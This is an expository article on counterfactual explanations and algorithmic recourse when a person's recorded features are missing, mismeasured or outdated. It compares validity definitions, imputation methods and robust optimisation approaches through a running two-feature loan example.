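# Robust and non-robust counterfactual explanations when input features are uncertain

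## What is a counterfactual explanation, and how can its input be uncertain?

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to change for a model to give a different, chosen output. Most of the research concerns automated decisions about people, such as lending, hiring and bail, where someone a model has turned down may want to know what would get them accepted next time. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave the idea its usual form: the model gave this score because certain variables had certain values, and it would have given a different score if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. A person can act on such an explanation without understanding how the model works.

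All of this assumes that the model has the person's correct feature values. *Algorithmic Recourse with Missing Values* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which it does not. A 32-year-old with a master's degree and two existing loans applies for credit to buy a car and leaves the income field blank. The applicant earns $30K, but the lender fills the blank with the average, $66K. The model rejects the application, and a standard method searches for the easiest change that would reverse the rejection. It recommends closing one of the two loans. That would be enough if the applicant earned $66K, but with an income of $30K they would still be rejected.

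Neither the rejection nor the advice reveals the problem, because the model rejects the applicant at either income and the advice does not mention income. If the lender still uses the $66K figure when the applicant returns, it may approve a loan that the applicant cannot repay.

### The basic problem and two ways to solve it

A classifier is a function *h* that assigns each input *x*, a list of feature values, to a class. Take a simple case adapted from Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*: an applicant has two features, both equal to 1, and the classifier accepts anyone whose features sum to at least 4. The applicant *x* = (1, 1) has a sum of 2, so the classifier rejects. It would accept the point *x'* = (2, 2), which is a counterfactual point. The difference between the two, δ = *x'* − *x* = (1, 1), is the recourse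 action, the change that the person has to make. Finding a good counterfactual point is an optimisation problem:

minimise cost(*x*, *x'*) subject to *h*(*x'*) = the desired class.

The cost is the size of the change, usually a distance in feature space, and the choice of distance affects the advice. Under the ℓ1 distance, which sums the absolute changes, (2, 2), (3, 1) and (1, 3) are all at distance 2, so the method may return any of them. Under straight-line distance, (2, 2) is the closest, at about 1.41. Wachter and colleagues recommended the ℓ1 distance with each feature's change divided by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature typically varies in the data. If the first feature varies twice as much as the second, the smallest change by this measure is to move the first feature alone, to (3, 1). They wanted this behaviour because an explanation that changes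 only a few features is easier to communicate.

Practical methods add further constraints. Some changes are impossible, such as getting younger or losing a doctorate. Others produce a combination of features that no real person would have. Plausibility is how closely the counterfactual point resembles real data, and it matters because a classifier can behave oddly on inputs unlike its training data. Wachter and colleagues noted that in image recognition, a barely visible change can flip the classification, apparently because the altered image lies slightly outside the space of real images.

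A non-robust method is one that treats the given input and model as exact. Two such methods recur throughout the literature. The first, from Wachter and colleagues, turns the constraint into a penalty and searches by gradient descent, which means repeatedly taking small steps in the direction that most reduces a loss:

minimise over *x'*: λ(*f*(*x'*) − *y'*)² + *d*(*x*, *x'*).

Here *f* is the model's numerical score, *y'* is the target score and *d* is the distance. The parameter λ sets how much a missed target counts against a larger change. The procedure solves the problem for one value of λ, then raises λ and solves again, until the score is close enough to the target. In the two-feature case, with the sum as the score, 4 as the target and the ℓ1 distance, λ = 1 gives a point whose features sum to 3.5. At λ = 10 the sum is 3.95, and at λ = 100 it is 3.995. The search creeps up on the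 boundary without reaching it, so an implementer has to aim past the threshold and decide when to stop. The version that Leofante and colleagues ran stops as soon as the point has crossed the boundary by a set margin. (Readers who compare papers should check which term λ multiplies. In the formulation that Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, give in their survey, it multiplies the cost, so a high value favours cheap changes over successful ones.)

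Gradient search is fast and works with large neural networks, but it needs a model whose score changes smoothly, which rules out decision trees. It can also settle in a local minimum, where every small step makes the loss worse although a better point exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore started from several random points and kept the best result. This helps but doesn't guarantee finding the best point, and the search can still end at one that the classifier rejects.

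Exact search avoids this. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) applies it to linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The method sets out a grid of allowed changes for each feature and gives every entry a variable that is 1 if the person should make that change and 0 if not. An integer-programming solver then finds the easiest combination that moves the weighted sum over the threshold, or proves that no combination on the grid can. This took less than a tenth of a second in the paper's credit-scoring experiments. The proof is useful because a gradient search can fail to find a workable action even when one exists.

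Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, extended exact search to neural networks with ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so one binary variable can record which of its two states it is in. Once all the states are fixed, the whole network is linear, but each extra unit doubles the number of possible combinations of states. Mohammadi and colleagues computed bounds on what each unit could output for inputs close to the person, which lets the solver discard many combinations early. On networks with two layers of ten units, their method found closer counterfactual points than DiCE, a gradient-based method, and did so faster. It is also designed to have full coverage, which means returning a counterfactual for every input, whereas DiCE failed for 2 of 500 people in a census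 dataset. The speed advantage does not last as networks grow, and on larger networks numerical problems in the solver sometimes left people without an explanation.

The counterfactual point that requires the smallest change usually lies on the decision boundary, as (2, 2) does with its sum of exactly 4, so even a small error in *x* can make it invalid.

### Where feature uncertainty comes from

The blank income field is a missing value. People leave fields empty because they do not know the answer or would rather not give it. Values can also be missing because equipment fails. Leofante and colleagues describe a model that uses temperature, pressure, humidity and steam pressure to predict whether a power plant's output will meet a target, but a faulty sensor returns no humidity reading.

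Measurement error is harder to notice because the field contains a number. If the first feature of the applicant at (1, 1) is recorded as 1.5, the method calculates a sum of 2.5 and recommends a total increase of 1.5. An applicant who follows this advice reaches 3.5 instead of the intended 4. Misreporting can cause the same problem. An applicant who overstates their income to look creditworthy receives advice suited to someone with that higher income. If the recorded value is too low, the advice still works in this example, but the applicant has to do more than necessary.

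Feature values can also be correct when the explanation is generated but change before the person acts on it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a bank that promises a loan to someone who increases their savings by a given amount. By the time the person has saved the money, their working hours have fallen slightly for unrelated reasons, and the classifier still predicts a default. The bank must either break its promise or make a loan that it expects to go bad. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, note that improving a debt-to-income ratio can take months and earning a degree takes years, while inflation and other trends change the person's other features. In their simulations, the stronger the trend, the fewer recommendations still worked by the time people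 acted on them. This was true even of methods that allow for error in the features, so allowing for error in today's values does not replace forecasting how they will change.

Errors in the starting point don't affect the result if the lender's advice gives a target value for every feature ("bring both features to 2") instead of a change ("raise each by 1"), as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues observe. Real advice seldom sets every feature, because some are beyond the person's control and because a short list of changes is easier to carry out. The features that the advice leaves alone keep their true values, whatever those are, so an unknown income could spoil a recommendation about loans.

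### Missing values and how to fill them in

The harm a missing value does depends partly on why it is missing. The statistician Donald Rubin distinguished three mechanisms in 1976, and *Missing Data in Clinical Research* (Austin, White and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them with medical and survey data.

- **Missing completely at random.** The chance that a value is missing has nothing to do with the person. A laboratory loses a blood sample.
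- **Missing at random.** The chance depends only on things that are on record. Doctors order a test less often for older patients, and every patient's age is known.
- **Missing not at random.** The chance depends on the missing value itself, even after accounting for everything on record. Affluent people are less willing to state their income.

The term "missing at random" is misleading, since the gaps in that case do follow a pattern, but one that the recorded data suffice to correct for. In the third case, the recorded data are not enough. If richer applicants hide their incomes, the average recorded income is too low for those who left the field blank, and the advice they get will tend to recommend a larger change than they need. If poorer applicants hide theirs, the recommended change will tend to be too small, and the advice will fail. Austin and colleagues stress that no statistical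 test can distinguish the second mechanism from the third, so an analyst has to use knowledge of the setting to judge which is more credible.

Almost every method for computing counterfactuals needs a complete input. The usual remedy is imputation, which replaces a missing value with an estimate. Mean imputation inserts the average of the recorded values. It is simple, but it ignores whatever else is known about the person and makes the data look less varied than they are. Nearest-neighbour imputation finds the few most similar people for whom the value is recorded and averages their values. The version described in *Imputation of missing values*, part of the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, measures similarity with a distance that can be computed even when other features are missing.

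Multivariate imputation by chained equations (MICE) uses regression to fill in missing values. As Austin and colleagues describe it, the algorithm first fills each gap with a random draw from the recorded values of the same feature. It then takes one incomplete feature, regresses it on all the others, and randomly perturbs the fitted coefficients to reflect their uncertainty. It draws a new value for each of that feature's gaps from the resulting distribution. The algorithm does the same for every other incomplete feature and repeats the cycle, typically 5 to 20 times, to produce one completed data set. Multiple imputation means running the whole procedure several times to produce several completed data sets.

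Suppose that four earlier applicants had features (1, 0.9), (1.2, 1.1), (3, 3) and (4, 3), and that an applicant whose true features are (1, 1) leaves the first one blank. Mean imputation fills in 2.3, which makes the sum 3.3. The method therefore recommends an increase of 0.7, which brings the applicant's true sum to only 2.7, short of the required 4. Averaging the two nearest neighbours, judged by the second feature, gives 1.1. A regression on the second feature also gives about 1.1, and MICE would draw a value near that. With 1.1 filled in, the method recommends a total increase of 1.9, which brings the true sum to 3.9, and the classifier still rejects the applicant. Better imputation reduces the shortfall from 1.3 to 0.1 but doesn't change the outcome, because the method recommends the smallest increase that reaches 4, and even a small overestimate of the missing feature makes that increase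 too small.

Recourse can require more accurate imputation than prediction does. scikit-learn's current guide recommends investing in imputation quality mainly for reconstructing the data, not for predicting from them. A prediction is often correct as long as the imputed input falls on the right side of the decision boundary, but a recourse action also depends on the distance to that boundary. Kanamori and colleagues found that single imputation often fails to show the classifier's decision after the person has acted.

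### Sets and distributions

Instead of using a single estimate, a method can represent an uncertain input with an uncertainty set or a probability distribution. An uncertainty set contains the feature values that the method treats as possible, such as every input within a distance ε of the reported one, without indicating which are more likely. A probability distribution adds this information by giving some values more weight than others. If a person's income is missing, the set might include every income from zero to some ceiling, while a distribution might favour incomes common among people of the same age and education.

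A set and a distribution support different guarantees. Suppose the applicant's second feature is exactly 1 and the first lies anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Given only this set, the total increase must be 2.5 to be certain to work, because the first feature could be as low as 0.5. If all values in the range are equally likely, the original advice, an increase of 2, works with probability one half, and an increase of 2.4 works with probability 0.9. A distribution therefore makes it possible to weigh a smaller increase against a higher risk of failure, which a set alone does not. But somebody has to estimate the distribution, and when values are missing not at random, the recorded data may represent it poorly.

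The model can also be a source of uncertainty. A lender may retrain its classifier before the applicant returns, or may have several equally accurate classifiers that disagree about the same person. Jiang and colleagues treat these as separate problems from changes in the input, and a method that guards against one of them does not automatically guard against errors in the features.

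## What does it mean for an explanation to hold when features are uncertain?

Suppose the classifier accepts applicants only if their two features sum to at least 4, and the applicant at (1, 1) leaves the first feature blank. The lender fills in 2, so the method starts from (2, 1). It advises raising the second feature by 1, the recourse action δ = (0, 1), to reach (2, 2), which the classifier accepts. But the applicant who follows this advice ends at (1, 2), which sums to only 3, and the classifier rejects them again.

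Whether the explanation held depends on what one checks. Leofante and colleagues, who give this example, distinguish two properties. Counterfactual validity means that the classifier puts the counterfactual point in the desired class, *t*:

*h*(*x'*) = *t*.

Recourse validity means that the recourse action leads to the desired class from the person's true features:

*h*(*x* + δ) = *t*.

If the method has the exact value of *x*, then *x* + δ is *x'*, and counterfactual validity and recourse validity are the same condition. If it uses an estimate *x̂*, then δ = *x'* − *x̂*, and *x* + δ is a different point from *x'*. Counterfactual validity is easy to test by running the classifier once on *x'*. Nobody can test recourse validity when the advice is given, because the test requires the missing value. Researchers can test it in experiments by deleting values from complete records and keeping the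 originals.

The wrong estimate also hides the true cost of getting accepted. The advice seems to cost 1, the distance from (2, 1) to (2, 2), but no action that costs less than 2 can get this applicant accepted, so an action that costs 1 must fail. Kanamori and colleagues state the general rule that if the classifier rejects both the true input and the imputed one, advice that costs less than the lowest-cost valid action for the true input cannot be valid. Advice that costs more can still fail if it changes the wrong features.

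### Conditions that a method can check

Since *x* is unknown, a method has to replace recourse validity with a condition on the values that *x* might have. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues require the action to work for every input *z* in an uncertainty set *B*:

*h*(*z* + δ) = *t* for every *z* in *B*.

Recourse validity follows if the set contains the true features, but otherwise the guarantee may be worthless to the person. Suppose the lender assumes that the missing feature lies between 1.5 and 2.5. The least favourable sum is 2.5, so an increase of 1.5 satisfies the condition, but the applicant at (1, 1) still ends half a point short.

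Kanamori and colleagues ask for less than certainty. They treat the true input as a random draw *X* from a distribution over the possible completions, and they require the expected validity of the action to reach a chosen level ρ:

P[*h*(*X* + δ) = *t*] ≥ ρ.

This probability describes the lender's uncertainty, since the action either works or fails for any one applicant. If the distribution is accurate and the expected validity is 0.75, the action works for three quarters of the applicants with the same reported features, but the lender cannot tell which ones. Setting ρ to 1 roughly recovers the worst-case condition, with the sampled completions as the uncertainty set.

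A different condition starts from the counterfactual point and asks whether it survives random noise. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, introduced it because people rarely carry out advice to the letter. Someone whom the lender tells to raise their salary by $500 may get a promotion worth $505, or one worth $499.95. For a valid counterfactual point, the invalidation rate is the probability that the noise ε undoes the result:

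P[*h*(*x'* + ε) ≠ *t*].

The same advice can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose the missing feature is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 4, and the noise on each feature is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table compares three pieces of advice that a method might compute from the imputed input (2, 1). The classifier accepts the counterfactual point in every row.

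| Increase in the second feature | Counterfactual point | Works for the true applicant at (1, 1)? | Expected validity | Works for every possible applicant? | Chance that *x'* survives noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | No | 50% | No | 50% |
| 2 | (2, 3) | Yes | 75% | No | 92% |
| 3 | (2, 4) | Yes | 100% | Yes | 99.8% |

An increase of 2 is enough for this applicant, but it would have failed if the missing feature had been 0.5. It also looks safer under the noise test than under expected validity, because the noise test covers only small errors around (2, 3), as if the imputed 2 were roughly right, while expected validity covers the whole range from 0 to 4.

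Stability is about something else, namely whether similar inputs receive similar explanations. One version, which Jiang and colleagues discuss in their survey, limits the distance between two people's counterfactual points to a constant multiple *k* of the distance between the people:

*d*(*x*₁', *x*₂') ≤ *k* · *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂).

This formula does not require an action to work from a misrecorded starting point. A method that sends both (1, 1) and (2, 1) to (2, 2) is perfectly stable on that pair, but the action it computes from (2, 1) fails for the applicant at (1, 1). Valid advice can also be unstable. Since (3, 1) and (1, 3) are equally close to (1, 1), a method might tell one applicant to raise the first feature and an almost identical applicant to raise the second, and both would be accepted.

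The two ideas are connected if one asks for stable actions instead of stable points. A method satisfies the worst-case condition by definition if it returns the same action for every input in the uncertainty set and that action is valid for each of them. Stable counterfactual points don't guarantee this, because different inputs need different actions to reach the same point.

### Why an input error can act like an execution error

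Let *e* = *x̂* − *x* be the error in the input. The person ends at

*x* + δ = *x* + (*x'* − *x̂*) = *x'* − *e*.

An applicant who follows the advice perfectly from a wrong record misses the counterfactual point by exactly the input error, in the opposite direction. In the example, the error *e* is (1, 0), so the applicant ends at (2, 2) − (1, 0) = (1, 2). A second applicant who starts at (2, 1) and raises the second feature as advised, but loses 1 from the first, also ends at (1, 2). The classifier receives the same two numbers in both cases, although the first applicant's error was in the record and the second's was in carrying out the advice.

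An action therefore works for every input within a given distance of *x̂* exactly when the classifier accepts every point within that distance of *x'*. So a method that protects against imprecise execution also protects against input errors of the same size, even if its designers never considered them.

The argument assumes that the advice names an amount to add and that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the second assumption independent manipulability. They write actions as amounts to add so that errors in the starting point carry through to the result.

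### Where the two kinds of error differ

The first assumption fails when the advice gives target values, because reaching a target removes the error in that feature but not in the others. In the example, "bring the second feature to 2" fails, as "add 1" does, because the first feature is still 1. If the method had aimed at (3, 1), which is equally close to (2, 1), "bring the first feature to 3" would have succeeded, although the applicant would have needed to add 2 instead of 1.

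Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, build their approach on this difference between the features a person should change and the features they should keep. A person can always recover from a setback in a feature they should change by continuing in the same direction until they reach the target. The extra change needed equals the size of the setback. This assumes that the person can track the feature's value, which is true of someone who withheld their income but not of a plant operator with a broken sensor.

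If a feature that the explanation assumes will stay the same changes, the person may be unable to undo it. Virgolin and Fracaros give the example of inflation, which a loan applicant cannot influence. If inflation rises sharply, as it might in a financial crisis, the bank may stop making that kind of loan, and no further effort by the applicant will help. Virgolin and Fracaros therefore judge an explanation partly by whether the person can still reach the desired class after it fails, and by how much more effort that would take.

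Accounting for possible setbacks can change which explanation is best. In an illustration with a heart patient, treating a vitamin deficiency has a cost of 3 and treating blood pressure has a cost of 4. The largest plausible setback would add 2.5 to the vitamin treatment and 1 to the blood pressure treatment. The worst-case totals are therefore 5.5 and 5, which makes treating blood pressure the better option in the worst case.

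An error in one feature can spread to the features it causally affects. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues represent these links with a structural causal model, which computes each feature from its direct causes and a background term specific to the person. In one of their examples, savings equal income plus a background term. If an applicant's income falls by 1 before they act, their savings also fall by 1, so a classifier that adds the two features computes a sum that is 2 lower.

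If income affects savings non-linearly, a typing error in the income field can make the method mispredict how savings will change, even though the error doesn't alter anyone's actual savings. In another of their examples, the second feature equals the square of the first plus a background term. Suppose the method takes the first feature to be 2 when it is really 1, and advises adding 1. It expects the square to go from 4 to 9, raising the second feature by 5. The square actually goes from 1 to 4, so the second feature rises by only 3. The input error of 1 leaves the person 1 short of the expected value in the first feature and 2 short in the second.

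Execution errors can also depend on the advice. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) models plans with several steps, in which the variance of the noise at each step is proportional to the size of the step and the noise accumulates across steps. Under this model, recommending a larger change to gain a wider margin also increases the noise. An input error exists before the first step, and its size does not depend on how large a change the plan recommends.

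Missing values pose another problem for the equivalence. The formula *x'* − *e* remains correct, but methods for noisy execution usually assume that *e* is small. In their experiments, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scaled each feature by its standard deviation and classed an uncertainty of 0.5 as very large. If values are missing completely at random, mean imputation has a root-mean-square error of one standard deviation, twice that amount.

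Enlarging the allowance for every feature until it covers such errors demands larger changes than necessary, because a lender with one blank field is uncertain about only one feature. If the method lets both features differ by up to 1 from the imputed input (2, 1), it has to allow for an applicant at (1, 0) and require a total increase of 3. If only the first feature can differ by up to 1, the worst case is (1, 1) and an increase of 2 is enough. The applicant would have to make the additional increase of 1 to guard against error in a number that the lender has on file. The sets that Kanamori and colleagues use avoid this by letting each missing feature range over all its possible values while every reported feature stays fixed.

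Imputation errors can also be biased in one direction, as when poorer applicants hide their incomes. Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrate their approach with noise centred on zero, under which advice aimed exactly at the boundary would work half the time. But if the lender fills in 2 for people whose true value is mostly near 1, the advice will fail for most of them.

### Four kinds of robustness

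Researchers use the word "robust" for protection against several different things. Jiang and colleagues sort the 35 methods in their survey into four kinds.

| Kind of robustness | What varies | What should stay the same | Methods listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model changes | The classifier, for example after retraining | The class of *x'* | 18 |
| Model multiplicity | The choice among classifiers of similar accuracy | The class of *x'* | 3 |
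| Noisy execution | The counterfactual point, slightly | The class of *x'* | 9 |
| Input changes | The input, slightly | The counterfactual point, approximately | 5 |

More than half of the methods address changes to the classifier, but they may also help with uncertain features, even though they weren't designed to. For example, *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) requires a group of plausible models to favour the desired class at the counterfactual point. Requiring more agreement moves the point further from the decision boundary, which can also keep the counterfactual valid despite some input error.

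But the size of that margin depends on the possible changes to the model, which may have little to do with the uncertainty in the features. Suppose a lender expects retraining to raise the threshold from 4 to at most 4.5. A method that guards against this might aim at (2, 2.5) from the imputed input (2, 1). The applicant at (1, 1) would then end at (1, 2.5), which fails even under the old threshold. Jiang and colleagues also cite a result that, for linear models, robustness to model changes and robustness to noisy execution are in general orthogonal, so a method that achieves one does not necessarily achieve the other.

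Even a single row of the table covers several different guarantees. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) finds that published scores for robustness to model changes are not comparable, and that guarantees against small changes to a model's parameters are of little use for predicting what happens after retraining. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim that a method is robust unless it specifies the uncertainty.

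The survey has no separate row for feature uncertainty and divides it between two others. It lists Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues under noisy execution, although their paper is about uncertainty in the features of the person seeking recourse. It also lists Virgolin and Fracaros there, and their examples include measurement corrections and delays. Input and execution errors are equivalent under two assumptions, and this placement is justified as long as both hold.

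The survey classifies missing values under input changes, as a special case in which two inputs differ only in the missing features. It cites Kanamori and colleagues, whose method is not among the 35 it lists. It adds that the explanation should ideally be valid whatever the missing values are, but the category's definition requires only similar counterfactual points. As the pair (1, 1) and (2, 1) showed, a method can fully meet that definition and still give the applicant advice that fails.

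The definition also fits badly because it applies only to similar inputs, while two possible values for a blank can be as far apart as the feature's range allows. It also requires the classifier to put the inputs in the same class, but different values for the blank may put them on opposite sides of the boundary. For example, when the second feature is 1, the classifier rejects the applicant if the blank is 2 and accepts them if it is 3.5.

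Some of the confusion predates this survey. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation method robust if its explanations stay the same or similar when circumstances change slightly. But their motivating case is a person who acts on an explanation and fails because other features or the model changed in the meantime. This person needs the explanation they already have to keep working, and giving similar explanations to similar people would not help with that. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) uses the same four kinds of robustness and describes robustness to input changes as stability.

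A clearer classification would record separately what is uncertain and what must hold despite the uncertainty. When features are missing, mismeasured or outdated, the input is uncertain and the recourse must remain valid. This case combines the source of uncertainty from the survey's fourth kind with a requirement like that of its third.

### When the model has no verdict to explain

All of these definitions take the desired class *t* as given. Usually *t* is the opposite of the model's current prediction. But a classifier that needs complete inputs makes no prediction for (–, 1), where the dash marks the missing value, so *t* can't be defined this way.

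Leofante and colleagues argue that in some settings this leaves the counterfactual explanation ill-defined. If a loan application is incomplete, the lender cannot apply its decision rule, even if the applicant's finances improve, so an explanation of how to become more likely to be accepted has no clear meaning. At the power plant with the broken humidity sensor, however, the operator can observe the plant's output without the model. If the output is too low, the operator can choose "meets the target" as the desired class and ask which change in conditions would achieve it. Leofante and colleagues therefore let the user specify *t* and judge the action by its effect on the plant's actual state.

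This contrast is slightly overstated. A loan applicant wants to be accepted, so *t* is clear in that case too. The applicant may not have a rejection to explain yet, although an incomplete form is sometimes enough to establish one. If the first feature can never exceed 2.5, then (–, 1) sums to at most 3.5, and the classifier would reject the applicant whatever the missing value is. The decision is uncertain only if some completions lead to acceptance and others to rejection.

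When a lender fills in a missing value, the classifier's verdict applies to the completed input, not necessarily to the applicant's true features. If the lender fills in 3.5 for the applicant at (1, 1), the classifier accepts and the method recommends no change, although the applicant's true features fall 2 short. If the true value is 3.5 and the lender fills in 2, the method recommends a change to someone who already qualifies. Kanamori and colleagues note both possibilities.

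Some models can classify an incomplete input directly. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, learns which branch to follow at each split when the relevant value is missing. Kanamori and colleagues tested whether this is enough to produce valid actions. They trained XGBoost classifiers on several datasets, deleted values at random, computed the action requiring the least change for each incomplete input, and checked whether it was valid for the original record. The share of valid actions fell markedly on every dataset as they deleted more values.

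In one credit case, the lowest-cost valid action for the complete record was to raise an external risk score by 20, at a cost of 1.35. When a single value, the percentage of instalment trades, was deleted, the method instead recommended lowering the risk score by 6 and changing three other features. This action cost only 1.14, but it failed when tested on the complete record. It does work on the incomplete record, so an applicant who followed the advice would get the promised verdict if the field were still blank, but would lose it if the lender then learned the true value.

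## How can a recommendation be made valid for every plausible feature value?

A lender that wants its advice to work for everyone in an uncertainty set must ask for more than the smallest sufficient change. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proved that the smallest change fails for somebody in the set, however small the set is.

### Why the cheapest advice fails

In the running example, the lowest-cost advice, with cost measured as straight-line distance, moves the applicant from (1, 1) to (2, 2), where the sum is exactly 4. If the first feature is actually 0.99, the same advice leads to a sum of 3.99 and a rejection. The theorem extends this to other classifiers. For any ε above zero, someone within ε of the recorded input will not get the favorable decision if they carry out the lowest-cost valid action.

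The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the action requiring the least effort worked for everyone within ε of the recorded applicant, including a person whose first feature is slightly lower. After taking the action, this person would end up exactly where the recorded applicant would by doing slightly less. Doing slightly less would therefore have been enough for the recorded applicant and required less effort, which contradicts the assumption that the original action required the least.

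This argument needs three conditions. A larger change must cost more than a smaller one. If a change is feasible, a smaller version of it must be feasible as well. Finally, if features affect one another, each person's background term must simply add to the effect of the other features. (The theorem states the first condition as strict convexity, which the ℓ1 distance lacks, but the proof only requires that shrinking the change lowers the cost.)

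The second condition often fails in practice because some features, such as the number of open loans or completed degrees, change only in whole steps. Suppose an applicant at (1.5, 1) can raise the features only in whole steps. The smallest valid recommendation is a total increase of 2, which brings the sum to 4.5. It stays valid under any error that lowers the sum by up to 0.5, even though it wasn't chosen for robustness.

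Virgolin and Fracaros prove a related result about setbacks, errors that leave a person short in the features they set out to change. If the counterfactual point is the closest one possible, any setback no larger than the planned change makes it invalid. If it didn't, the point the person reached would be in the desired class and closer to where they started, so the original counterfactual would not have been the closest.

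Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how small an error in the features can make a recommended action fail. They trained linear models and neural networks on five datasets: census records, German credit data, a partly simulated loan dataset and two datasets on reoffending. For people whom the models rejected, they computed the smallest action that would reverse the decision, then used an adversarial attack to search for the smallest error that would make it fail. Errors of between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² standard deviations were enough. In the census data, where the standard deviation of age is 13.6 years, this range is seven minutes to seven weeks of age. Recommendations for linear models failed with the smallest errors, because the search for an action can find the exact optimum, which lies on the decision boundary.

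Since the attack searches for the most damaging direction, these figures don't measure how often real errors are harmful. An error that pushes the person further into the accepted region does no damage.

### Raising the threshold of a linear classifier

A linear classifier accepts an input if the weighted sum *w* · *x* is at least a threshold *b*. A person who acts on a record with error *e* ends at *x'* − *e*, so their score is *w* · *x'* − *w* · *e*. If the error can have any direction but its size is at most ε, the most it can take off the score is ε times the dual norm of the weights, written ‖*w*‖\*. The dual norm is defined as the largest value that *w* · *e* can take when *e* has size 1. The action therefore works for everyone in the uncertainty set exactly when

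*w* · *x'* ≥ *b* + ε‖*w*‖\*.

This is the original condition with a higher threshold. In the running example, both weights are 1 and the Euclidean norm is its own dual, so ‖*w*‖\* is √2, or about 1.41. With errors of up to 0.5, the threshold rises from 4 to 4.71. The nearest point that meets it is about (2.35, 2.35), and the distance to travel rises from 1.41 to 1.91. The least favourable person in the set starts at about (0.65, 0.65), and following the advice takes them to (2, 2), which exactly meets the original threshold of 4.

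The allowance depends on the shape of the uncertainty set as well as its size. The table compares different interpretations of "an error of up to 0.5" in the running example.

| Errors allowed for | Dual norm of the weights | New threshold | Total increase required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The absolute errors add up to at most 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| The Euclidean size of the error is at most 0.5 | 1.41 | 4.71 | 2.71 |
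| Each feature can be off by up to 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

A lender can use the higher threshold in its existing method, such as the integer program that Ustun and colleagues developed for linear classifiers, and keep any constraints on plausibility or fairness. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the remedy with allowances from 0.001 to 0.5 standard deviations, then searched for errors that would undo the resulting actions. Every error that did so was only just larger than the allowance, so the actions were robust and no more demanding than the guarantee required.

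### Finding the worst case in other models

For a neural network, no single correction to the threshold covers every direction in which the boundary might curve. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replace the formula with a search that has two levels, called min-max because it minimises the cost of the action while maximising the damage that an error could do:

1. Start with no change to the features and a weight λ on getting accepted.
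2. Hold the action fixed and look for the person in the uncertainty set for whom it fails by the most. The method does this by gradient ascent on the classification loss and moves back into the set whenever a step leaves it.
3. If the classifier would accept that person after the action, stop and return the action.
4. Otherwise, take a gradient step that reduces the cost of the action plus λ times that person's loss. Discard any part of the step that is not feasible, then go back to step 2.
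5. If the action settles down without success, increase λ and continue.

In the running example, the hardest person to help starts at (0.65, 0.65). An action of (1, 1) takes them to a sum of only 3.29, so the method keeps enlarging the action until it reaches about (1.35, 1.35). If the uncertainty set contains only the recorded input, step 2 has nothing to search and the procedure becomes ordinary gradient search. (Anyone who implements it should check the direction of λ. The algorithm in the main text raises λ to put more weight on acceptance, while the appendix describes lowering it by a tenth each round for the same purpose.)

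The method loses its guarantee in step 2 when the classifier is a neural network. Gradient ascent finds the true worst case for a linear classifier, but for a neural network it can stop at a local maximum, a person who is harder to help than anyone nearby but easier to help than someone elsewhere in the set. If the classifier accepts this person, the method returns the action even though it may fail for someone else. In the experiments, the neural-network actions withstood attack when the allowance was 0.001 or 0.01 standard deviations. Some failed at 0.1 or 0.5, although they were much less fragile than the actions requiring the least effort.

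Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023), restore the guarantee by finding the worst case exactly. They designed the method for people who cannot follow advice precisely, so it returns a region of valid counterfactual points. If the region is a box, the person gets an interval for each feature and can choose any combination of values within the intervals. An error in the recorded features shifts the result in the same way as an error in following the advice, so the box also protects against recording errors when the features can change independently.

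The method alternates between two problems. The master problem finds the closest point that remains valid under every perturbation on a short list, which initially contains only "no perturbation". The adversarial problem then searches the whole box around that point for the perturbation that most violates the validity condition. If the violation is larger than a small tolerance, the method adds that perturbation to the list and solves the master problem again. Otherwise, it stops.

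Suppose each feature in the running example can be off by up to 0.5. The first solution to the master problem is (2, 2). Solving the adversarial problem gives the perturbation (−0.5, −0.5), which lowers the sum to 3. After this perturbation is added to the list, the master problem's solution becomes (2.5, 2.5), and no perturbation in the box brings that sum below 4. The applicant learns that any values between 2 and 3 for both features will be accepted.

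Each master problem is easier to satisfy than the full problem, so its solution is never farther from the original input than the closest robust point. When the method finds no further violation, its current point is therefore the closest robust point, up to the tolerance. Maragno and colleagues show that this happens after finitely many rounds if the features are bounded and the model's score is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the score changes by at most a constant times the change in the input.

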